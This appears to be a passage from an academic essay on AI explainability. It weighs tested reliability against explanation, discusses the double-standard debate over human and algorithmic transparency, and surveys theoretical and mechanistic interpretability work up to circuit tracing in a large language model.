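Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general position called computational reliabilism. They argue that people can have good reason to believe an algorithm's results if they have shown it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. This applies an older idea from the theory of knowledge. Someone who sees that a shirt is blue knows its colour because her colour vision is usually accurate, even if she can't explain how it works. Similarly, the evidence that an algorithm is reliable comes from outside it, such as its record on earlier patients.

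Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque algorithm only moves the problem to the explanation. Suppose a dermatologist has a network that classifies skin cancers, and a second program that shows how a mole's size, shape and colour led to each answer. She needs a reason to think the second program describes the network correctly. If she can't follow that program either, she is no better off, however convincing its explanations look.

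The danger is real, since some saliency maps failed the tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran. But if testing can justify trusting an opaque network, it can also justify trusting an opaque method of explanation. The argument also does not apply to a readable model, which needs no second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma themselves think reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but not, by itself, in acting on it. If a reliable network predicts that a tumour will probably grow slowly, a patient of 85 might reasonably leave it alone, while a patient of 40 might want it removed. Neither patient can decide what to do from the network's record alone.

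### Where testing falls short

If a model makes a mistake on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* test cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no mistakes in 3,000 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the model errs less than once in 1,000. She has learned very little about a mistake that happens once in 100,000 cases, which a model used on ten million patients would make about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that future patients will be like the ones in the test.

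A network's test performance did not fully carry over to another institution in a case that John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018. They trained the network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. The researchers scored the network by the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

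The network had probably learned an accidental cue, which was where each X-ray came from. Someone who ignored the lungs and rated every X-ray from Mount Sinai above every one from the NIH would have scored 0.861. Networks can easily pick up this cue, since the researchers trained one to recognise an X-ray's source and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then varied the mix of training images. When both institutions had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the two institutions it was trained on. When one had ten times the rate of the other, its score improved on those two institutions but not in Indiana.

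The usual test, on new X-rays from the same hospitals, could not have exposed this because the cue worked there too. The result is eight years old, but using a more powerful network won't by itself solve the problem, since it should be at least as good at recognising a hospital.

A further test, in Indiana, revealed the problem, which supports the case for testing. But someone has to decide which further tests to run, and there are too many possible cues to test them all. Explanations can suggest where to look, as LIME did when it exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting".

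A model's predictions can also be reliable but unsuited to the decision they are used for. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The model was right about their risk under the usual care, but if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have been in great danger. Testing the model on past records would not have revealed this danger.

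One remedy is to approve a model only for the exact task on which it has passed its tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is sensible, and it doesn't require anyone to examine how the model works. But in this case, researchers noticed that the two tasks differed because they could see that the model was using asthma to make its predictions.

### The double-standard argument

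In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent, and a court sentenced him to six years of detention, partly because an algorithm had rated him at high risk of reoffending. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had rated him. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) describe his case in *The Human Black-Box* and point out that judges also assess defendants every day without explaining how they reach their conclusions.

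Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
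2. If opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, then the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern that opaque AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

This conclusion is stronger than the one Zerilli and colleagues draw. They support a right to explanation but object to asking machines for a kind of explanation that nobody asks of people.

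They base this on a distinction between practical reasons and the inner workings of a decision. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. These reasons explain her decision well without describing what happened in her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together, and the physical stance, which explains it by physics and chemistry. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence explains it in the same way as Mary, and appeal courts don't require an account of the judge's brain activity.

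Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should give explanations of the same sort. For an insurance decision, these might state how much each fact about a driver counted, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done less of her driving at night. These are attributions and counterfactuals, so the argument depends on methods with known limits. An attribution can't show whether a lender requires both of two conditions or accepts either one, though a human lender who gave her reasons could say which.

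They also consider the objection that one algorithm may decide millions of cases, while a judge decides only a few. They answer that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or an algorithm decides. This is a good principle, but it may demand more of algorithms than they suggest. Supreme courts publish long reasons that lawyers can examine for mistakes, so an algorithm that decides a million loans should perhaps have to meet that standard rather than the one for a single bank clerk.

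### What people think they understand

Bonezzi and colleagues tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. They asked 400 people online to consider how either a judge or an algorithm assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Half rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The others had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. The researchers also ran two experiments of about the same size on job interviews and medical scans.

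| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Each average comes from a separate group of about 100 people, so the table doesn't show how any one person's rating changed. Having to explain the process lowered the average by 2.13 points for the judge and by 0.93 for the algorithm. It also narrowed the gap between them from 1.39 points to 0.19. The gap for recruiters shrank less, from 1.77 to 0.80.

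The researchers suggest that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another human would make it the same way. To test this, they told some of another 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the others that people find it very difficult. This time each participant rated their understanding both before and after explaining. Among those told it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist also lost less confidence when they had to explain a radiologist's work, presumably because they had claimed less understanding at the start.

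This is good evidence about how well people feel they understand a decision, but not about how opaque the decisions are. The researchers recruited members of the public and did not compare their explanations with how any judge or algorithm decides. Even if judges could explain their decisions perfectly, a member of the public who had never heard those explanations might still lose confidence when asked to explain a decision. Whether experts know the causes of their own judgments is a separate question, which psychologists have studied by testing experts.

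The experiments support the suspicion of Zerilli and colleagues that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. This may well explain why many people worry more about algorithms than about people. It doesn't show that the worry is mistaken, because a worry can be reasonable even if many people have a bad reason for it.

### Are AI systems as transparent as people?

Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people often get the causes of their own decisions wrong and invent reasons afterwards. Since explanation methods such as LIME can also misdescribe a model's decision, people and machines may seem equally opaque.

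However, a reason a person gives can affect what he does next. On what some philosophers call the mindshaping view, giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent, but says, and believes, that she lacks experience. If he then hires someone with even less experience, his colleagues may accuse him of inconsistency, so he has a motive to make experience count from now on. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into defending the opposite of a political opinion they had just given, and many still held the new opinion a week later. LIME's explanations don't affect a model's later decisions in this way, because LIME doesn't change the model it describes.

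This may make a person's reasons a better guide to his later decisions, but the recruiter's explanation was still false when he gave it, and his new consistency doesn't help the woman he rejected. It also works only if other people notice when he is inconsistent. The recruiter may be easier than a model to hold to his word, but colleagues who see a few of his decisions a month will often miss an inconsistency. A model is easier to check, because an engineer could run ten thousand invented applicants through it in an afternoon.

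AI systems are harder to compare with people when they work on images. A loan model uses income and credit history, which people already treat as reasons. An image recogniser may use an arithmetical combination of pixel values that no language has a word for. Changing one pixel to blue might make the network label an image as a dog, but nobody would call that a reason, whereas a radiologist can at least point to a shadow on the lung. Researchers have found names for some of these combinations, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, so whether an AI system is as transparent as a person depends on the model and on how much work people have done to interpret it.

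### Would equal transparency be enough?

Hill argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, it isn't a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. We can put up with opacity in people because the hidden processes behind their decisions are stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. No judge will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of how a machine might carry out an instruction disastrously. AI systems change much faster than people, and they vary more because engineers give them different data and goals. Hill also argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but a model may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways.

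Hill says this isn't a double standard, because he would also refuse to trust people whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as those of AI systems. He offers little evidence that people are more uniform than AI systems, though, and judges who see the same case can disagree. The paper-clip example also depends on a prediction about future AI that many people reject, as he acknowledges. Jordan's experiment supports him better, since networks that differed only in their random seed could give different answers for the same photograph.

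Hill's argument is most persuasive for situations that nobody has tested. We have a fair idea of what a doctor will do with an unfamiliar X-ray machine because we have lived among people all our lives, but we had no such idea about the pneumonia network until someone tried it in Indiana. If that is right, people who accept tested reliability in place of explanation should agree with him that equal transparency isn't enough, because most of what we know about a network comes from its test results, while we know a great deal about people without testing them.

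Vaassen notes that Günther and Kasirzadeh also think a double standard would be justified. One argument for it is that engineers can examine and change a machine's design, which nobody can do with a brain. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given the wrong angle for the plane, and the stabilising software, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high gives its reason for acting, but an engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that a single faulty sensor could produce that belief.

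It is fair to ask engineers for this kind of explanation, since they can often get it and are responsible for what they build. The crash shows that a machine's inner workings can matter, but programmers wrote the Boeing software by hand, so the crash doesn't show that anyone could describe those workings for a deep network. Where nobody can, demanding such an explanation amounts to demanding that the network not be used, and we must again weigh that against the tumours a less accurate model would miss.

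Vaassen's own objection applies equally to people and machines. A hiring system could be perfectly reliable and fair but give no reasons for its rejections. An applicant with weak references couldn't find out that her references are the problem, so she couldn't get better ones or plan her career around the decision. For Vaassen, this undermines her autonomy, her ability to shape her life through her own choices. A human committee that kept its criteria secret would harm her in the same way. To avoid this harm, she needs to know what caused the outcome and how changing the cause would change the outcome, but not how the system stores information about references.

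Reliability can't stand in for explanation here, because the applicant doesn't doubt that the system is reliable. How much a person loses without an explanation depends on the decision. A job applicant can often improve her references, but a patient can't change whether a mole is cancerous, so the patient loses less if she knows only that the diagnostic method is nearly always right.

Some philosophers appeal instead to a duty of consideration, which requires anyone making a decision about a person to take into account the facts that bear on her case and ignore those that don't. A parole officer who tosses a coin fails in this duty even if the coin gives the right answer. An officer who follows an opaque model with an excellent record has better grounds for the decision, but still can't say whether the model's answer depended on anything relevant about this prisoner. More testing would partly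 answer this objection. For example, if the officer changes the postcode in the prisoner's file and the model's answer changes too, something irrelevant has probably affected it.

In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, trust, planning and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. A radiologist could meet this standard by pointing to the signs of cancer in a scan, whether or not the network had used them. That may be all a patient needs to decide whether to have an operation, but it is a poor safeguard against accidental cues. A doctor at Mount Sinai could have justified many of the pneumonia network's correct diagnoses by pointing to the lungs, and would have had no reason to suspect that the network was partly responding to which hospital the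 image came from.

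## Whether knowing the mechanism explains each decision

Knowing a model's mechanism doesn't always let researchers explain each of its decisions, even when the mechanism is simple. It does for the two-pixel detector, where anyone who has the rule can put in the two numbers, and for the network that adds numbers on a circle. But if researchers worked out exactly how the pneumonia network weighed signs of disease against signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, they still might not be able to say why it flagged a particular patient.

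The economist Friedrich Hayek drew a similar distinction in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955). He thought discussions of scientific method relied too much on classical physics, and that other sciences may have to work differently because their subjects differ. Economists and evolutionary biologists can often explain the principle on which something works but not a particular event. Hayek's best illustration was Darwin's theory, which describes a general pattern whose details nobody can fill in. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (2018) connects his view to more recent philosophy of science, which distinguishes explanatory models from models that explain specific events.

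*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, identifies two obstacles to explaining particular events. The first is a lack of data. Economists can write equations that relate the prices and quantities of all goods, but they can't collect the figures they would need to calculate every price. The second is an incomplete theory. If the equations leave out variables that matter, even complete data won't be enough.

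Engineers have every weight in a neural network and every pixel of its input. Hayek treated explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same process, so by his standard an engineer who ran the network would have explained its decision. Few people who ask for an explanation would accept that. For most networks, engineers lack a theory, meaning a description of what the weights compute. It is harder to say what they would still lack if they had one.

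Hayek also thought that predictions differ only in degree. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 2174* (2017), he compares predicting the second of the full moon with predicting only that the moon won't be full tomorrow. He adds that learning there is no water on a journey may matter more than most positive predictions. Partial knowledge of a mechanism can be similarly useful. Someone who knew only that the pneumonia network responded to the hospital could have warned that it might do worse at other hospitals, even if they couldn't explain any single diagnosis.

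### A vote with 1,001 voters

A machine takes 1,001 yes/no votes and outputs "yes" if more than half of them are yes. That sentence fully describes the mechanism for all 2<sup>1001</sup> possible combinations of votes, a number with 302 digits.

In one case, 600 people vote yes, so the machine outputs "yes". There is no good way to say which votes were responsible. Any 501 of the yes votes would have been enough whatever everyone else did, and there are more than 10<sup>115</sup> ways to choose them. No single vote was necessary, because 100 yes voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. Shapley values, measured from a baseline where nobody votes yes, would give each yes vote 1/600 of the credit, which is fair but doesn't single out any of them.

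This decision has a short, correct explanation that follows directly from the mechanism: 600 of the 1,001 votes were yes, and 600 is more than half. The explanation is short because the machine reduces all the votes to a count, which people already understand. But it doesn't mention any particular vote, so whether it is good enough depends on what the person asking wants to know.

A hypothetical lender's model records 1,001 small facts about each applicant and approves anyone for whom more than half are favourable. It refuses a woman who has 401 favourable facts. The lender can tell her that she needed 501, and that changing any 100 of her 600 unfavourable facts would have been enough, but no single fact caused the refusal. She would know exactly how the model works and still not have the kind of reason lenders usually give, such as a missed payment.

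### A chess engine

A traditional chess engine also follows a rule that a person can learn in a few minutes. It generates each move it could make, each reply its opponent could make, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with a formula, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. Then it works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the highest score.

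If every position offers 30 moves, looking five moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) leads to 30<sup>5</sup>, or 24.3 million, final positions. The engine can skip most of these, because once it has found one strong reply to a bad move, it doesn't need to look for others. But even if it always happens to look at the best moves first, it still has to check thousands. To show that its chosen move is good, it needs a good answer to each of the opponent's 30 options on each of the opponent's two turns, which takes 30 × 30 = 900 final positions. To reject another move, it needs to find strong replies for the opponent that hold up against all 30 of its own options on each of its two remaining turns, which takes another 900. With 29 moves to reject, justifying the chosen move takes 27,000 final positions in total. This is about a thousandth of the full search, but still far more than anyone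 could follow.

Like the voting machine, the engine decides by a simple comparison. It might have moved its knight because that move scored 0.7 and the next best scored 0.6. This explanation also follows from the mechanism, but it is much less helpful than the vote count. Everyone can see how each vote affects the count, whereas the score of 0.7 comes from one final position among millions, and we can't see why play should lead there without repeating much of the search.

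Some of the engine's moves have short explanations. If a move gives checkmate, that alone explains why the engine chose it. The same known mechanism can therefore allow a short explanation for some decisions but not others.

### Computations without a shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result much faster than by running all its steps. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that training tends to produce such processes. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The stones visibly fit together, but the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available.

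Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than ordinary networks. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell takes its colour from its neighbours in the previous row, using one of two fixed rules. Each training step changes the rule at one randomly chosen place and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. In one task, a pattern that starts from a single cell had to survive for exactly 50 steps and then die out. Training succeeded, but different runs found different solutions, most of which looked complicated and had no identifiable plan. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but training normally didn't find it.

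This shows that training can miss a simple mechanism even where one exists. It is weaker evidence that the solutions training does find are irreducible. Wolfram says only that we can expect them to be irreducible, and he relies heavily on how complicated the pictures look. The weights of the modular addition network also looked like a jumble until Nanda and colleagues recognised the trigonometry in them. Weight decay had helped to tidy up that network, whereas keeping random changes that do no harm has no comparable effect.

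Even if Wolfram is right about irreducibility, it implies less about single decisions than he suggests. A network runs in a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut to predict its output. A process can also lack a shortcut and still be easy to explain. For example, someone has to check at least 501 votes to be sure of the vote's result, but can explain that result in one sentence. Wolfram needs to show that no intermediate quantity, like the count, summarises how the computation reached its answer, and the lack of a shortcut doesn't show this.

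He does allow that irreducible processes always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where a shorter description works. The smooth curves that appear when engineers plot a large network's error during training may be an example, but he doubts that such regularities will explain how a network handles information. He also thinks machine learning would probably lose most of its successes if it were restricted to understandable computations. This seems too pessimistic, at least for tables of data, where readable models often do nearly as well as opaque ones.

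### Whether the trace is already an explanation

Wolfram grants that we can trace every step of an irreducible process. Some people would say that nothing more is possible or necessary. The trace is accurate and includes every step that led to the output. If a person finds it too long to read, that seems to be due to the person's own limitations.

One reply draws on contrastive accounts of explanation, which hold that someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't name the alternative. Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". Snow in the background might explain why it didn't choose "husky", and pointed ears why it didn't choose "bus". Both questions are about the same decision with the same trace, so providing the trace doesn't answer either.

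A trace records what the network did with this photograph. Whether the snow made the difference depends on what the network would have done without it, and to find that out someone has to run the network again or reason about its weights. So even a reader with unlimited patience would not find both answers in the trace.

Contrastive questions can make an explanation much shorter. We can't take in 27,000 positions, but if we ask why the engine didn't move its bishop, the answer may be that the bishop move loses the queen in two moves. This answer covers only one alternative, but it is often all a player wants to know.

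Comparing a decision with an alternative doesn't always explain much. If we ask why the machine with 1,001 voters output "yes" rather than "no", we learn that 100 voters would have had to switch, but not which ones. Comparing the result with an earlier vote explains a little more. If 480 of the same people voted yes last year and another 120 have now joined them, those 120 explain why the result changed, although any 21 of them would have been enough. Someone who knows the mechanism can answer all these questions, but the mechanism doesn't determine which one to ask.

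### Reasons for one case and for all cases

Computer scientists have made these ideas precise enough to prove theorems about them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, consider a model *f* that takes *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. A set *S* of inputs is a local sufficient reason for the output on a case *x* if

*f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>rest</sub>) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*

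The left side is the model's output when the inputs in *S* keep their values from *x* and all the others take their values from *z*. As long as the inputs in *S* keep their values, the output cannot change. Such a set is an answer to "why?", while an answer to "why not?" is a contrastive reason, a set of inputs that could reverse the output if their values changed. A set is sufficient exactly when the inputs outside it are not a contrastive reason. In the vote, 501 yes votes are sufficient because only 99 other yes votes remain, and reversing the result takes 100.

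A set of inputs is a global sufficient reason if it is a local sufficient reason for every case *x*, which means that those inputs determine the output whatever their values are. Researchers usually look for small sufficient reasons because they assume these are more meaningful. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any input from it would make it insufficient.

One decision can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number grows in proportion to 2<sup>*n*</sup>/√*n*. The voting machine reaches this worst case when everyone votes yes, because any 501 of the 1,001 votes are then a minimal sufficient reason. By contrast, every model whose output isn't constant has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason.

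To prove that the minimal list is unique, we show that if two lists are both globally sufficient, so are the inputs they share. If two cases, *x* and *y*, agree on the shared inputs, we can build a third case that copies *x* on the first list and *y* on the second, because *x* and *y* agree wherever the lists overlap. The third case must have the same output as *x*, since they match on the first list, and the same output as *y*, since they match on the second. So *x* and *y* have the same output, and the shared inputs are sufficient. Two different minimal lists therefore can't exist, because the inputs they share would form a smaller sufficient list.

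This difference affects how hard it is for a computer to find the smallest sufficient set:

| Model | Smallest set for one case | Smallest set for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is usually manageable. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete problems are probably harder still. These comparisons assume widely believed conjectures, such as that P and NP are different.

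A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. To explain one decision, we can calculate how much each input contributes and list the inputs, largest contribution first, until the rest can't reverse the result. This method doesn't show whether an input could matter in some other case. Suppose all the weights are positive whole numbers, the model fires if the total reaches the threshold, and one input has a weight of 1. That input matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly one less than the threshold. A computer can check this quickly if the numbers are small, but if there are hundreds of inputs and the weights are hundreds of digits long, no known method is fast in every case. A person could therefore read the entire model and still be unable to say which inputs ever make a difference.

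For trees and networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is harder for one case than for all cases at once. To find the global set, a program can start with all the inputs and try removing them one at a time, in any order, because there is only one minimal set. A single case can have several minimal sets, so the order matters. For example, a rule might approve anyone who has A, or both B and C, and an applicant might have all three. If the program removes A first, it must keep both B and C. If it removes B first, it can then remove C, which leaves A alone, the smallest set. With many inputs, the program may have to try an enormous number of sets. In a neural network, even checking whether one set is sufficient is coNP-complete, so global sets are also hard to find, though less hard than sets for a single case.

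The global explanation in these results is only a list of inputs, and it leaves out the mechanism, which is how those inputs combine. For the voting machine, the list contains all 1,001 votes, since each of them can tip a close result. The list would be the same for a machine that output "yes" only if everyone voted yes, or only if the number of yes votes was odd. For an image recogniser, the list probably includes nearly every pixel. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that a network's general workings are easier to discover than its reasons for one decision.

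The list can still show whether a model ever uses an input directly. Bassan and colleagues prove that every input is either redundant in all cases or necessary in at least one, and that an input is necessary in a case exactly when changing it alone would reverse the output. If postcode isn't on a lender's list, the lender can prove that the model never discriminates by postcode directly, though other inputs might act as proxies for it. If postcode is on the list, the model would treat at least one possible applicant differently if only her postcode changed.

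Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a computer can find explanations of it efficiently. This definition is convenient for proving theorems but odd as a measure of what people can understand. The voting machine is a linear model with equal weights, so a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly. But that reason is a list of 501 votes, which doesn't help a person understand the decision.

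Reasons can be shorter if they only have to make the output likely, not certain. Bassan and colleagues also study the share of all possible completions that leave the output unchanged when we fix only some inputs. If we fix 50 of the yes votes, about 95% of the ways of filling in the other 951 still give "yes". With 100 fixed, it is more than 99.9%. These figures treat all completions as equally likely, as if the remaining voters tossed coins, but real voters and pixels don't behave like that. Any other 50 yes votes would also give the same result. For linear models and neural networks, this share is equally hard to compute for one case and for all cases.

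### Understanding as a shorter proof

If a mechanism doesn't always provide a reason for each decision, we need another way to tell whether a claimed mechanism amounts to understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose measuring how far knowing the mechanism shortens a proof about all of a model's decisions. The voting machine is an extreme case, because the rule lets us prove in one line how it behaves, which we could otherwise establish only by running it on all 2<sup>1001</sup> cases.

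They tested the idea on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. They trained 151 of these models with different random seeds, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The model attends much more to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller. If the input is 20, 22, 21 and 5, then 22 gets about 73% of the attention, 21 gets 21%, 20 gets 6% and 5 gets almost nothing. The model therefore outputs 22, and the mechanism explains this decision well.

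The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use different amounts of this knowledge. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. The table lists four of these kinds, with the approximate number of arithmetic operations each takes and that minimum, averaged over the 151 models.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the model | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
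| The separate parts of the model, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.31% |
| More of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for limiting errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing the parts of the model makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. This kind of proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The shorter proofs guarantee less, even though they use more understanding, because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. For example, the models contain weights that respond to the order of the numbers. Removing the part of these weights that affects attention only changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part does almost nothing in practice. But a proof that ignores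 these weights must allow for the possibility that they always push the model towards a mistake.

Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to tighter guarantees. This makes the method less likely to mislead than a persuasive picture, because an account that misdescribes the model will produce a weak guarantee or a long proof. But the strength of the guarantee also depends on how clever the proof is. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use about the same amount of knowledge about the model, by the researchers' own measure, but a difference in technique halves the guarantee. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that someone misunderstood the model, or only that they haven't found a good way to limit the errors.

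*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts compact proofs as a general test for mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them, because the test rewards both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation that merely lists every output would be accurate but wouldn't shorten the proof. The paper also cites further work using this approach by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

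These proofs are about average accuracy, so they don't have to explain any single output, and the outputs that people most want explained may be the ones the mechanism doesn't cover. An average model in the experiment was wrong on about 13,000 of its 16.8 million inputs. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" can't explain those mistakes. The researchers found that copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only 2,401 inputs, so most of the mistakes must have other causes, probably close calls and the small leftover weights treated as noise in this account.

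The noise is also the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models. Gross and colleagues found that when nobody knows how the errors in different parts of a model combine, a proof has to allow for the worst combination, whose total can grow quickly even if the actual errors are small. Even for their models, which had one layer and one attention unit, the better of the two shortest proofs in the table guaranteed an accuracy almost 30 percentage points below the true one. For a model with a hundred layers, a proof based on a correct account of the mechanism might not guarantee any accuracy.

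## Whether large models hold a mechanism short enough to understand

Researchers have worked out nearly all of how a small network adds two numbers, but nobody has come close to doing this for a large language model, a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Such a model might contain a mechanism that a person could learn, if someone could separate it from the billions of weights that carry it out. Or Lillicrap and Kording might be right that there is no short description to find.

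A long description can still be usable if people can look up one entry without reading the rest, as in a telephone directory. So the number of features in a model matters less than whether people can study them a few at a time.

### More features than neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these numbers in turn. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and layers called MLPs use neurons to process each token separately.

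A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, as some neurons in InceptionV1 do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this as a major challenge to interpreting a network. The usual explanation is again superposition, in which the network spreads each feature across many neurons.

For example, superposition lets two neurons store three features. Suppose that "cat" sets the neurons to (1, 0), "tax" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" to (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If only "cat" is active, the readings are 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the others, which count as zero, so the next layer reads all three features correctly. If "tax" is also active at a strength of 0.4, the neurons are at (0.8, 0.35). The reading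 for "cat" falls to 0.8, and the reading for "tax" is −0.1, so the next layer misses "tax". Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

Sparse autoencoders rely on this to separate the features again. An autoencoder turns the model's activations *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and then turns *f* into a copy *h′* of the activations. In the standard version, training minimises

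|*h* − *h′*|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Many of them hoped to list every feature in a model this way, which might let them check, for example, that the model will never lie.

### Tracing one answer

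In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way to link features into a diagram of how a model reached one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the diagram an attribution graph. They build it as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of copying the activations it receives. Each of its features reads from one layer and can affect all the later ones.
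2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model made of features that people can often name.
3. Run the original model on one prompt. Copy its attention patterns into the replacement model, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that both models give exactly the same output on this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature that it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two.
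5. Remove the features and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and errors and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
6. Group similar features by hand and name the groups.
7. Suppress or strengthen a group in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5, for a total of 1. This simple sum is possible because the researchers hold attention fixed.

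*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, although the researchers think such a shortcut operates alongside the two steps.

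Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure for ordinary use could be quite different.

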